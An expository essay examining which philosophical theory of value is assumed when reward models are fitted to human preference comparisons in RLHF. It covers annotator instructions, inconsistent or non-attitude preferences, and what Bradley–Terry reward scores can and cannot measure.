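# What theory of value is implicit in preference-based reward modeling

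## Reward models, preferences and three accounts of goodness

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, the reward score, to an AI system's response to a prompt. Developers fit it to records of which of two responses people preferred. They then train the AI system, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to produce responses with high scores. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Developers still use it when turning a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions.

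Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that a reward model "scores any piece of input text on how good it is", and a few paragraphs earlier calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Both descriptions are natural, but they don't quite fit together. A reward model learns to predict which response people choose. Treating its output as a measure of how good a response is requires some view of how choice, preference and goodness connect. Such views belong to the theory of value, the part of philosophy that asks what it is for something to be good.

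### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, and it has four steps. First, the developer collects comparisons. An annotator, someone whom the developer pays or asks to judge responses, reads a prompt with two responses and picks one. Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat after thorough reheating. One response, two sentences long, correctly advises throwing the rice away because bacteria that grow in it can leave a toxin that heat does not destroy. The other, four paragraphs long, compliments the user on a thoughtful question and on hating waste, explains how high heat kills bacteria, and wrongly concludes that the rice should be fine. An annotator who has never heard of the toxin would have trouble spotting the error. Whatever the annotator's reasons for choosing, the dataset gains one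 preference comparison, which records the prompt, the response they picked and the one they rejected.

The developer then combines the comparisons. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reward models as trained on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers. If two annotators disagree about the rice, the pool contains two conflicting records. The reward model usually has no information about who made which choice or what they knew.

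The developer then fits the reward model, which is usually a language model adapted to output a single number as a response's score. Under the standard statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Fitting adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. If annotators mostly pick long, flattering answers, such answers will tend to score highly, even on prompts that no annotator saw. Lambert lists a bias towards length among the method's known problems.

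Finally, the developer trains the AI system against the reward model. The system generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. No annotator takes part at this stage. Some developers skip the reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. They still need the preference data, so most of the same questions apply.

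Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. Lambert describes RLHF as one of a wider set of "post-training" methods, which includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can verify. The companies' own documents show that they still use comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection". Google's summary of Gemini's training data (2026) lists human-preference data, as did Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* in November 2025.

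AI systems also do some of the annotators' work. According to Anthropic's January 2026 post *Claude's new constitution*, Claude produces training data, including rankings of possible responses, using a written statement of the values Anthropic wants it to have. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company trains models towards it and evaluates them against it. A rubric is narrower than either document and states what a good response to one particular prompt must do. OpenAI's alignment blog gives the example of a prompt to which only a single haiku is an acceptable response, with a grader model to check for compliance. OpenAI uses those rubrics for evaluation, while Lambert devotes a section to rubrics as feedback for training. A rubric for the rice question might require that the response tell the user to throw the rice away.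 Its writer decides in advance which feature of a response matters, whereas a comparison alone leaves that open.

### Preferring, judging better, and having a reason

An annotator may enjoy the long answer about the rice, find the short one brusque, and prefer to receive the long one. The same annotator may know about the toxin and hold that the short answer is better, which is a judgment about value rather than a preference. People often make such judgments against their own preferences, as when a reader admits that the novel they abandoned is better than the thriller they finished in a night. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for Anthropic's models, denying that helpfulness means "pleasing the user" and treating a user's immediate desires separately from their long-term flourishing.

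There is a reason to prefer the short answer, because it is true and a user who follows it will avoid food poisoning. This reason applies even to an annotator who has never heard of the toxin, prefers the long answer and judges it better.

The word "reason" has two uses here. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, while a motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may be her motivating reason too. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still be a normative reason for the tax, but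 it would not be her motivating reason.

Annotators can do the same. One chooses the short answer because it is right about the toxin. Another, paid per comparison, gives up on the long answer halfway through and picks the short one to save time. Their choices produce identical records in the dataset, but only the first annotator responded to what makes the answer good.

Normative reasons also have weights. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Similarly, the long answer's warmth towards an anxious user is a reason to prefer it, but doesn't outweigh its being wrong about food poisoning. A choice between the two responses reveals at most which one the annotator thought had the stronger reasons in its favour. An annotator who chose the short answer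 may have given warmth a good deal of weight or none.

Philosophers disagree about whether facts a person cannot know affect what that person ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case from Judith Thomson in which someone comes home and flips a light switch, which through a freak coincidence badly burns a neighbour. On some views the person ought not to have flipped it, but on "perspectivist" views only facts within the person's reach count, so flipping it was fine. An annotator who knows nothing about the toxin is in a similar but milder situation. Perspectivists could say that this annotator did nothing wrong in choosing the long answer, but almost everybody would still say that the long answer is worse. Careful, honest annotation can therefore produce comparisons that favour the worse response.

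### Three accounts of goodness

On the preference-satisfaction account, something is good, or good for someone, because it satisfies preferences. One response is better than another because it satisfies the relevant preferences more fully.

On the fitting-attitude account, something is good because it merits a favourable attitude, and better than something else because it merits being preferred. Something can merit an attitude that nobody has towards it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives the example of being lovable, which means being someone it is fitting to love, whether or not anyone does.

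In 1998, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a version of this idea called the buck-passing account, in which to be good is to have other properties that give reasons to respond favourably. The name comes from his further claim that goodness itself gives no reason, so the "buck" passes to those other properties.

Defenders of the three accounts can all agree that the short answer about the rice is better. On the preference-satisfaction account, it is better because the user wants to stay well more than they want a compliment, and the short answer helps them stay well. For a fitting-attitude theorist, it is better because it merits being preferred to the long one. For a buck-passer, the reasons to prefer it are that it is true and that its two sentences make the warning hard to miss, and its being "better" is not a further reason.

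Suppose a user knows all about the toxin and would still rather have the compliments and risk a bad night. On a simple preference-satisfaction account, the long answer is now better for this user. The other two accounts do not imply this by themselves, because what the user prefers does not settle what merits preference or what reasons there are. A buck-passer might count the user's wish as one reason among others and weigh it against a false statement about food safety. Users like this are presumably rare. A reward model fitted to ordinary annotators' choices would give each answer the same score whichever account is correct, so the scores alone cannot show which account to believe.

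### What would have to be true of value

The theory of value implicit in reward modeling is whatever would have to be true of value for the reward score to measure it. The training method itself has no beliefs, but anyone who uses the score to measure value relies on these assumptions, just as anyone who reads the temperature off a column of mercury relies on mercury expanding evenly as it warms.

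A reward model's score measures the value of a response only if several conditions hold. Because the score is a single number, all responses to a prompt must fall on one scale, with no two too different to rank. Annotators' choices must follow value closely enough for their mistakes to cancel out when pooled. Mistakes that most annotators share do not cancel out, so if most believe that reheating makes rice safe, adding annotators only makes the wrong score more precise. Because the same prompt and response get the same score, the response's value must not depend on who receives it, except through what the prompt contains. Finally, the link between features and value in the comparisons must also hold for the new responses that the system produces when it is optimized to score highly.

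Lambert and colleagues trace a related set of assumptions through the history of economics and control theory. They argue that RLHF assumes that human preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, and that a higher reward corresponds to better behaviour. Some economists reject the measurement assumption because people have preferences about their own preferences and about one another's. Reinforcement learning also developed around problems with stable rewards, such as winning a game or using the least energy, whereas people's preferences change over time. For reasons like these, Lambert and colleagues prefer to treat a reward model as a target for optimization rather than an accurate representation of human values.

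*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, presents the approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback. This seems right about the content of the values, since a developer could collect comparisons from utilitarians or from Benedictine monks and fit a reward model to either. It is much less convincing about their form, because whatever the monks care about has to be recoverable from pairwise choices and expressed as one number.

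These conditions don't require the preference-satisfaction account, although critics most often read that theory into the method. Someone who thinks that goodness consists in meriting preference can accept them all and treat annotators' choices as evidence of merit, much as a wine competition treats its judges' votes as evidence about the wine. On the preference-satisfaction account, the choices are evidence of what makes a response good only if the data contain the right people's preferences. The data contain the annotator's preferences, not those of the person with the pot of rice.

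### An audit of the alignment literature

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, could settle some of this by saying what they take value to be. Mostly they don't, according to Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started with four heavily cited alignment papers, all about training on human preferences or feedback or closely related to that work, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They worked down from the most cited, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of them read each paper and answered a list of questions about it, such as whether it defines value and whether it treats values as "revealed preferences" or "prescribed principles".

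They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and principles did in 9%. The technical framework in 87% used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly, which means it treated what matters as a quantity to make as large as possible.

The figure for preferences partly reflects the sample, since papers that cite the founding work on learning from preferences are likely to use preferences. It describes the line of research that grew out of RLHF better than it describes alignment research as a whole. Smart and colleagues call the figure for utility maximization unsurprising, because maximizing a reward is built into the method. The missing definitions are more informative because the team had already excluded papers in which values were a side issue.

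The reliability of the audit's figures depends on how often its readers agreed. The text gives an average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rows of the audit's table average about 70%. Readers agreed 85.5% of the time on preferences versus principles and 84.2% on utility maximization, so those findings look reasonably solid. They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, which makes the 79% figure somewhat less reliable. Agreement fell to 52.8% on whether a paper's conception of values is "thin" (instrumental and calculating) or "thick" (descriptive and rooted in a social setting), so the finding that 66% of papers are thin and 3% thick deserves little weight. The same is true of the results on whether papers treat value as one thing or many (54.0% agreement) and as fixed or changing (51.0%).

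Smart and colleagues conclude that anyone who adopts preference optimization is committed to believing that values are, among other things, individual, rational, static and reducible to a single dimension. The single dimension does follow if the score is supposed to measure value, but most of the other claims don't. A reward model fitted this year could measure this year's values, and the Bradley–Terry model allows inconsistent choices. A researcher can also use the method without thinking that it measures value. One of the audit's four starting papers, OpenAI's 2022 report on the InstructGPT model, describes its procedure as aligning the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's own labelers and researchers, and explicitly not to human values in any broader sense.

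## What an annotator's choice records

One annotator might choose the short answer about the rice because it is right, and another might choose it to save time. A third might like short answers, and a fourth might guess that the developer wants brevity. A dataset of "preferences" can therefore contain judgments of quality, personal liking, guesses about the developer's wishes, and choices that reflect no attitude toward the answers, all in the same format. The mix depends partly on what the developer asked the annotators.

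### What developers ask for

Two projects from 2022 show how much the request to annotators can vary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to infer, as best they could, what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. The annotators also had to consider things the user might not have mentioned, such as truthfulness and possible harm, using written instructions and their own judgment. So OpenAI was mostly asking annotators to guess what someone else wanted rather than to say what they liked themselves. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong, since the annotators had only the prompt to go on.

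The standard also changed during the project. The team put helpfulness to the user first for training, but told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model was therefore trained on comparisons made under a standard that the researchers themselves ranked second. The evaluation instructions also combine several criteria. Annotators could choose a much more helpful output over a slightly more truthful one, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to use their personal preference, asking which output they would "rather receive" from a customer assistant.

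Annotators could also rank two outputs as tied, and the interface encouraged this when the outputs seemed about equally good. The team dropped the ties before fitting the reward model, so a judgment that neither output was better had no effect on the scores, even though it may have been the most accurate judgment of some pairs.

Anthropic gave its workers much more freedom when it collected the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A worker compared two responses and labelled the one they considered more helpful or more harmless, depending on the task. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, says the company collected the two kinds of data separately and, for harmlessness, also asked workers to write prompts likely to draw out harmful responses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the team's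 statement that it mostly let workers interpret the two concepts "as they see fit". Anthropic banned a few people who supplied very poor data but did not filter workers by how often they agreed with anyone, whereas OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off in hiring. Coyne also quotes the InstructGPT team's statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

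A more recent source of comparisons comes with hardly any instructions. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two responses to their own prompt and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that nothing stops them from clicking at random. They give each user an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1. If a share *p* of people would prefer the first response, the chance that this user picks it is

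½ + η(*p* − ½).

A user with attentiveness η = 1 picks the first response with probability *p*, and a user with η = 0 picks each response half the time. A user who prefers one model's responses to another's 60% of the time may be paying full attention to two fairly evenly matched models, or may have an attentiveness of only 0.2 and would always choose the first model's responses if fully attentive. Both explanations fit the choices equally well, so Cai and Li need outside information, such as expert labels on a few dozen examples, to tell them apart.

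Users were asked to choose because they know their own needs, yet the model's ideal annotator follows the preferences of the population instead. The simplest version assumes the same average win rate for everyone, so a careful user with unusual needs who picks each model half the time looks exactly like someone who isn't reading.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three accounts of what annotators' choices are supposed to contribute. In the extension model, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to judge every response themselves. Annotators try to choose as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a choice they disagree with.

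On the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something the designers did not know. This may be a fact, such as whether the rice is safe, or what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a certain joke offensive. On the authority model, the choices bind the designers to some degree because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature" that represents the wider population, and a legislature's vote can settle what to do even if it isn't the correct answer to any question.

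Each role calls for a different way of running the project. Coyne's recommendations come to roughly this:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own answers, or measure agreement | A yes-or-no verdict usually suffices, since disagreement is noise |
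| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement between annotators | A yes-or-no verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or the designers' answers, since people really differ | Keep the percentages |
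| Authority | A random and representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement or the designers' answers | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

InstructGPT fits the extension model well, as Coyne says. Its annotators would have been an odd group to set a standard for everyone anyway, since in OpenAI's survey of them 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Coyne's view that Anthropic's data "clearly" follow the evidence model is less convincing. The team's appeal to the "wisdom of the crowd" supports it, but the team also said that it wanted to test its training techniques, not to define or prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. For that purpose, the workers' choices may not need to be evidence of anything in particular.

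Combining extension with authority makes no sense, because annotators cannot have authority over designers who hired them for agreeing with them and overrule them when they don't. Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, unless the designers simply want annotators to track the facts or the community's view. An annotator who tries to track both what the designers consider harmful and what is harmful will serve neither aim properly when the two differ. Evidence and authority combine more easily. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example of a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

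Coyne finds small inconsistencies in both 2022 projects. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which mixed the researchers' judgments into the workers' independent ones. OpenAI tested applicants on their ability to spot sensitive speech and asked how well they could do so for different groups, which looks like a search for evidence in a project built on extension. This second criticism seems too strict, because OpenAI wanted annotators who were "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups", and a designer who wants that is a good example of Coyne's own exception.

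A more serious problem is that the instructions often don't specify the annotator's role. OpenAI told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether to go by company policy, community standards or their own understanding of those words. Coyne thinks that different annotators will answer this differently, and that the confusion may help explain why they often disagree. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, which OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so selecting for agreement with the researchers did not obviously make annotators agree more with one another. All 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey said that the instructions had made their task clear, but they may have each understood the task slightly differently.

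Coyne proposes annotating each quality separately and giving each its own role. Judging a medical dosage requires evidence about facts, while judging offensive language requires evidence about a community's views. The designers can choose between an excited and a neutral tone themselves, but a representative group should decide how a system handles political controversies. For the rice question, people who know about food safety would judge whether the answer is true, and someone else would judge whether it is too brusque. The developer would still have to decide how much brusqueness matters relative to food poisoning. Coyne concedes this, but replies that a single overall comparison already involves weighing the two and leaves the weighting unstated.

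The roles also fit the three accounts of goodness differently. With extension, the reward model predicts the designers' choices, which might express their preferences or their considered views about what merits preference. Treating an annotator's choice as evidence about facts suits a fitting-attitude theorist or a buck-passer, who can hold that a sincere choice is mistaken or that an expert's choice counts for more than a novice's. It also suits someone who holds the preference-satisfaction account and wants to know which response would satisfy the user, which is close to what OpenAI asked. Treating the choice as evidence about a community's views suits a version of the preference-satisfaction account in which the community's preferences are the relevant ones.

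Authority is different because it needn't involve a claim about value. People who lose a vote can accept the result and still think the other option was better. If annotators' choices have authority, a reward score fitted to them predicts what the group would decide, and a developer can have good reason to respect that decision without believing the winning response is better.

### Answers without a preference behind them

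Preference-based reward modeling assumes that annotators have preferences to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at other times. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that much of the data used for RLHF has the same problem.

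One classification sorts annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference to express. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so the answer might change with the wording or the day. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as a confusing task or an annotator who didn't read the response. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's actual values or tastes, and tends to survive rewording and the passage of time. Only non-attitudes and artifacts are worthless as a guide to what people value. A constructed preference can still be informative, since someone who chooses one response in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference for it.

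To see how often these problems occur, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for annotators who had scored nearly the same thing twice. They counted a gap of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as an inconsistency. In PRISM, where people score chatbots' responses, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were.

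Both figures probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved an identical response, so some of the other gaps may reflect real differences between responses. The PluriHarms pairs came from seven pairs of prompts, and four of those differ in ways that ought to affect the score. For instance, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and its partner asks for days of abuse with injuries. An annotator who rates the second 20 points higher has noticed a real difference, but that gap is included in the 36%. The other three pairs are a fairer test because they make the same request in different words, and 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings on them differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

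Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed PRISM's inconsistent pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were the same, and classified them by hand. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

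Examples like the greeting are hard to dismiss, but the proportions are not very informative. The 57% is a share of the 44 inconsistent pairs, not of all annotations. The classification also depends partly on content, because a non-attitude is by definition a response to something that gives no basis for a preference, so it makes sense that every inconsistency about a greeting or a thank-you was classified as one. Finally, the data are scores rather than comparisons, and someone whose scores shift by 30 points from one day to the next might still pick the same response every time they saw two side by side.

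Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out inconsistent annotators can change which prompts a majority judges harmful. They took each PluriHarms annotator's ratings on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided their variance by the variance of random sets of the same person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person rates prompts on one theme similarly. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50 for harm. They report that removing the high-ratio annotators flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they list 17 prompts that flip when only the more consistent half votes and 11 that flip when only the less consistent half does.

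This is a large effect, but the ratio is a doubtful measure of consistency because it compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme. Someone who gives every prompt about animal cruelty a 90 gets a low ratio, while someone who gives the milder cat prompt 50 and the graphic one 95 gets a higher ratio. The half labeled inconsistent may therefore include some of the most discerning annotators, and the other half may include people who react to the topic without reading closely. Some flips may also be due to chance, since only five people are drawn. The result suggests that the choice of annotators can change which prompts count as harmful. It doesn't show that filtering moves the verdicts closer to anyone's genuine preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

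An annotator's answers can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. An annotator who takes it to mean supportive might choose the long, kind, mistaken answer about the rice every time, however the prompt is worded. Their preference would be genuine and would pass every consistency test, but it would be about comfort, while the dataset is meant to be about help. Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, which means that the same question measures different things in different people. To detect it, researchers have to compare patterns of answers across groups or ask annotators what they thought the question meant.

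The same can happen to all the annotators at once. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey that asked people how much they "like" one answer and how much they "prefer" it, treating the two as different wordings of one question. The two may be equivalent, but with either wording, people were not asked whether the answer was good.

### Describing a response and judging it

A developer might try to avoid these difficulties by asking about plain features of the output. OpenAI partly did this in the InstructGPT project. Annotators at first judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how customers would use the output. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. It seems that a developer could use answers like these to work out whether a response breaks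 a rule.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested that idea in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023). They wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. In the descriptive condition, participants said which of the features an image or comment had, without seeing the code. If they ticked any, the researchers counted a violation. In the normative condition, participants read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition.

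People found fewer violations when they had to judge whether a rule was broken, although the two methods should logically give the same results. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Up to 63% of the meals that people found hard to agree on received significantly different labels in the two conditions. Telling participants in the descriptive condition what the judgment was for, such as whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", did not remove the gap. Neither did asking about compliance instead of violation, or switching the order of the verdict and the features.

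Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a poor description, but ruling that it breaks the building's code could mean that someone loses their pet. For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to say that the feature was present when they were judging the rule as well. The verdicts were therefore still tied to the features, but the standard for counting a dog as large seems to have depended on the purpose of the question.

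The difference carried over to machine-learning models. Models trained on the descriptive labels wrongly reported violations more often than models trained on direct verdicts. Training on the descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20–40% of the labels or throwing away at least half the data.

This matters for any developer who uses feature labels to judge harm. The effect may well be smaller for preference comparisons, because an annotator who becomes more lenient towards both responses equally will still judge the more harmful one to be more harmful. The study's participants also all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and its rules were deliberately simple.

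### Discretion in applying principles

Annotators who are given written principles still have to make some decisions themselves. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares them to judges who have to apply general laws to particular cases, and distinguishes three situations. Principles are in consensus when at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They are in conflict when two of them favour different responses. For example, accuracy may favour telling a patient about possible serious illnesses, while avoiding anxiety favours leaving them out. In the third situation, no principle favours either response, so the annotator has to choose without guidance from the principles.

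Buyl and colleagues studied how annotators use this freedom in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and in a Chinese dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which response was favoured by each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The principles conflicted in only 15–20% of cases. When the principles agreed, the annotators' recorded choice still went against them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data. In the PKU data, this happened for 14.4% of overall preferences, 14.0% of safety judgments and 20.0% of helpfulness judgments.

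Buyl and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which is too harsh. Nobody gave Anthropic's workers those 21 principles, and the company had told them to use their own ideas of harmlessness. A consensus can also be thin, since one principle is enough if the other 20 favour neither response. GPT-4o may also misjudge what a principle favours. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the consensus in under 1% of cases, as expected, since the consensus was based on its own judgments. On Anthropic's data, however, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Some of the 28.9% is probably carelessness, but some may come from workers who acted on a good principle that was not on the list.

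The conflicts are more informative about what the workers cared about. In Anthropic's data, their choices most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least often favored being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. This is roughly what one would hope for from workers asked to pick the more harmless response. But the workers did not favor any principle every time, so even a worker who gave high priority to rejecting cruelty sometimes let something else outweigh it, and the dataset does not record what.

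## What the reward score estimates

Developers usually turn the comparisons they collect into numerical scores with a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time. The method isn't specific to AI or value, and works just as well for ranking chess players from the games they win.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a positive number called its strength. The chance that an annotator chooses A over B is A's share of their combined strength:

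P(A over B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

A response with strength 3 therefore wins three-quarters of its comparisons with a response of strength 1. A neural network can also output negative numbers, so Lambert writes each strength as the exponential of a score, exp(*r*), which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*r*(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

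The probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 point in A's favor makes it 73%, and a difference of 3 points makes it 95%. Equivalently, the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A.

Real choices can violate this formula, because it requires odds to multiply. If annotators choose A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, the formula holds only if they choose A over C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

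Training finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. For each comparison, the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose the long answer about the rice currently scores 2 points more than the short one, which predicts that 88% of annotators will choose it. Each choice of the long answer then adds 0.13 to the total penalty, and each choice of the short answer adds 2.13. The developer adjusts the network's parameters to make the total as small as possible.

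If many annotators compare the same two responses, the penalty is smallest when the predicted share equals the actual share. So if 70% choose the long answer, which could give somebody food poisoning, its fitted lead is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. But real datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, so the reward model has to estimate the share from choices between other, similar responses.

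### No zero point

Only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt affect the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a developer can add the same number to all the scores for a prompt, and use a different number for each prompt, without changing any predicted choice. Scores of 1.85 and 1 for the two rice answers fit the data exactly as well as 101.85 and 101, or −4.15 and −5.

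A score does not show whether a response is good, because the comparisons are at most evidence about which response is better. If both answers had been wrong about the toxin, the better-written one would probably have received the higher score, and that score could have been any number.

Scores for different prompts aren't comparable either. A reward model might give the long rice answer 1.85 and an excellent haiku 0.4, but no annotator chose between them. One network produces both numbers, so its scores may well follow some pattern across prompts, but the comparisons give no reason to trust it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, write that a score of 0.8 "has no stable meaning" across prompts, or even across saved versions of the same model.

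A developer could create a zero point by including the same stock refusal in every prompt's comparisons and setting the refusal's score to zero. A positive score would then mean that annotators tend to choose the response over a refusal. But refusing is a much better response to some prompts than to others, so zero would not mark the same quality for every prompt.

### How often and how strongly

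The fitted lead reflects how consistently annotators choose one response over the other. Treating it as strength of preference requires an assumption about noise. The standard assumption is that an annotator's impression of each response is its true utility (how much they value it) plus a random error, and that they choose the response with the higher impression. If the errors are equally large in every comparison, people choose more consistently when the true difference is larger, so consistency measures strength. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to one distribution of these errors, and other distributions give other formulas.

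Whitfill and Slocum give a good reason to doubt that errors are equally large everywhere. In one of their examples, two responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone chooses the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

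A spelling mistake can even count for more than a medical error because it is easier to see. If 20% of annotators miss the medical error, the accurate answer leads by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. If nobody misses the spelling mistake, the best-fitting lead for the correctly spelled answer is infinite, and only a limit on training or a penalty on large scores keeps it finite.

This matters because training usually maximizes the average score over many prompts, and a change that improves some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during one training run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start. They also prove that no method that uses only choices can always find the system a developer would most prefer, because choices don't show how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with one on another. This holds even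 if all the preferences are the developer's own.

One remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five people made more than 25,000 of these judgments and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. In one pair where people said they would pay a lot, the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair where they would pay little, both responses correctly explained what a nuclear family is.

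A model trained on payment amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This is weak evidence against Bradley–Terry scores, because only one of the models had learned from amounts, log-odds are not in units of money, and the payments were hypothetical. Systems trained on the amounts also did better on separate benchmarks, such as Arena-Hard, which is more persuasive.

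Meta used a simpler method to train its Llama 2 language model. According to Lambert, it set a margin from the ratings of the two responses, so the reward score of a response rated 5 had to exceed that of one rated 2 by an extra 3 points to get the same penalty. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale. Strength of preference may matter less in practice than the theory suggests, or a five-point rating may be too crude to measure it.

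### A mild majority and a strong minority

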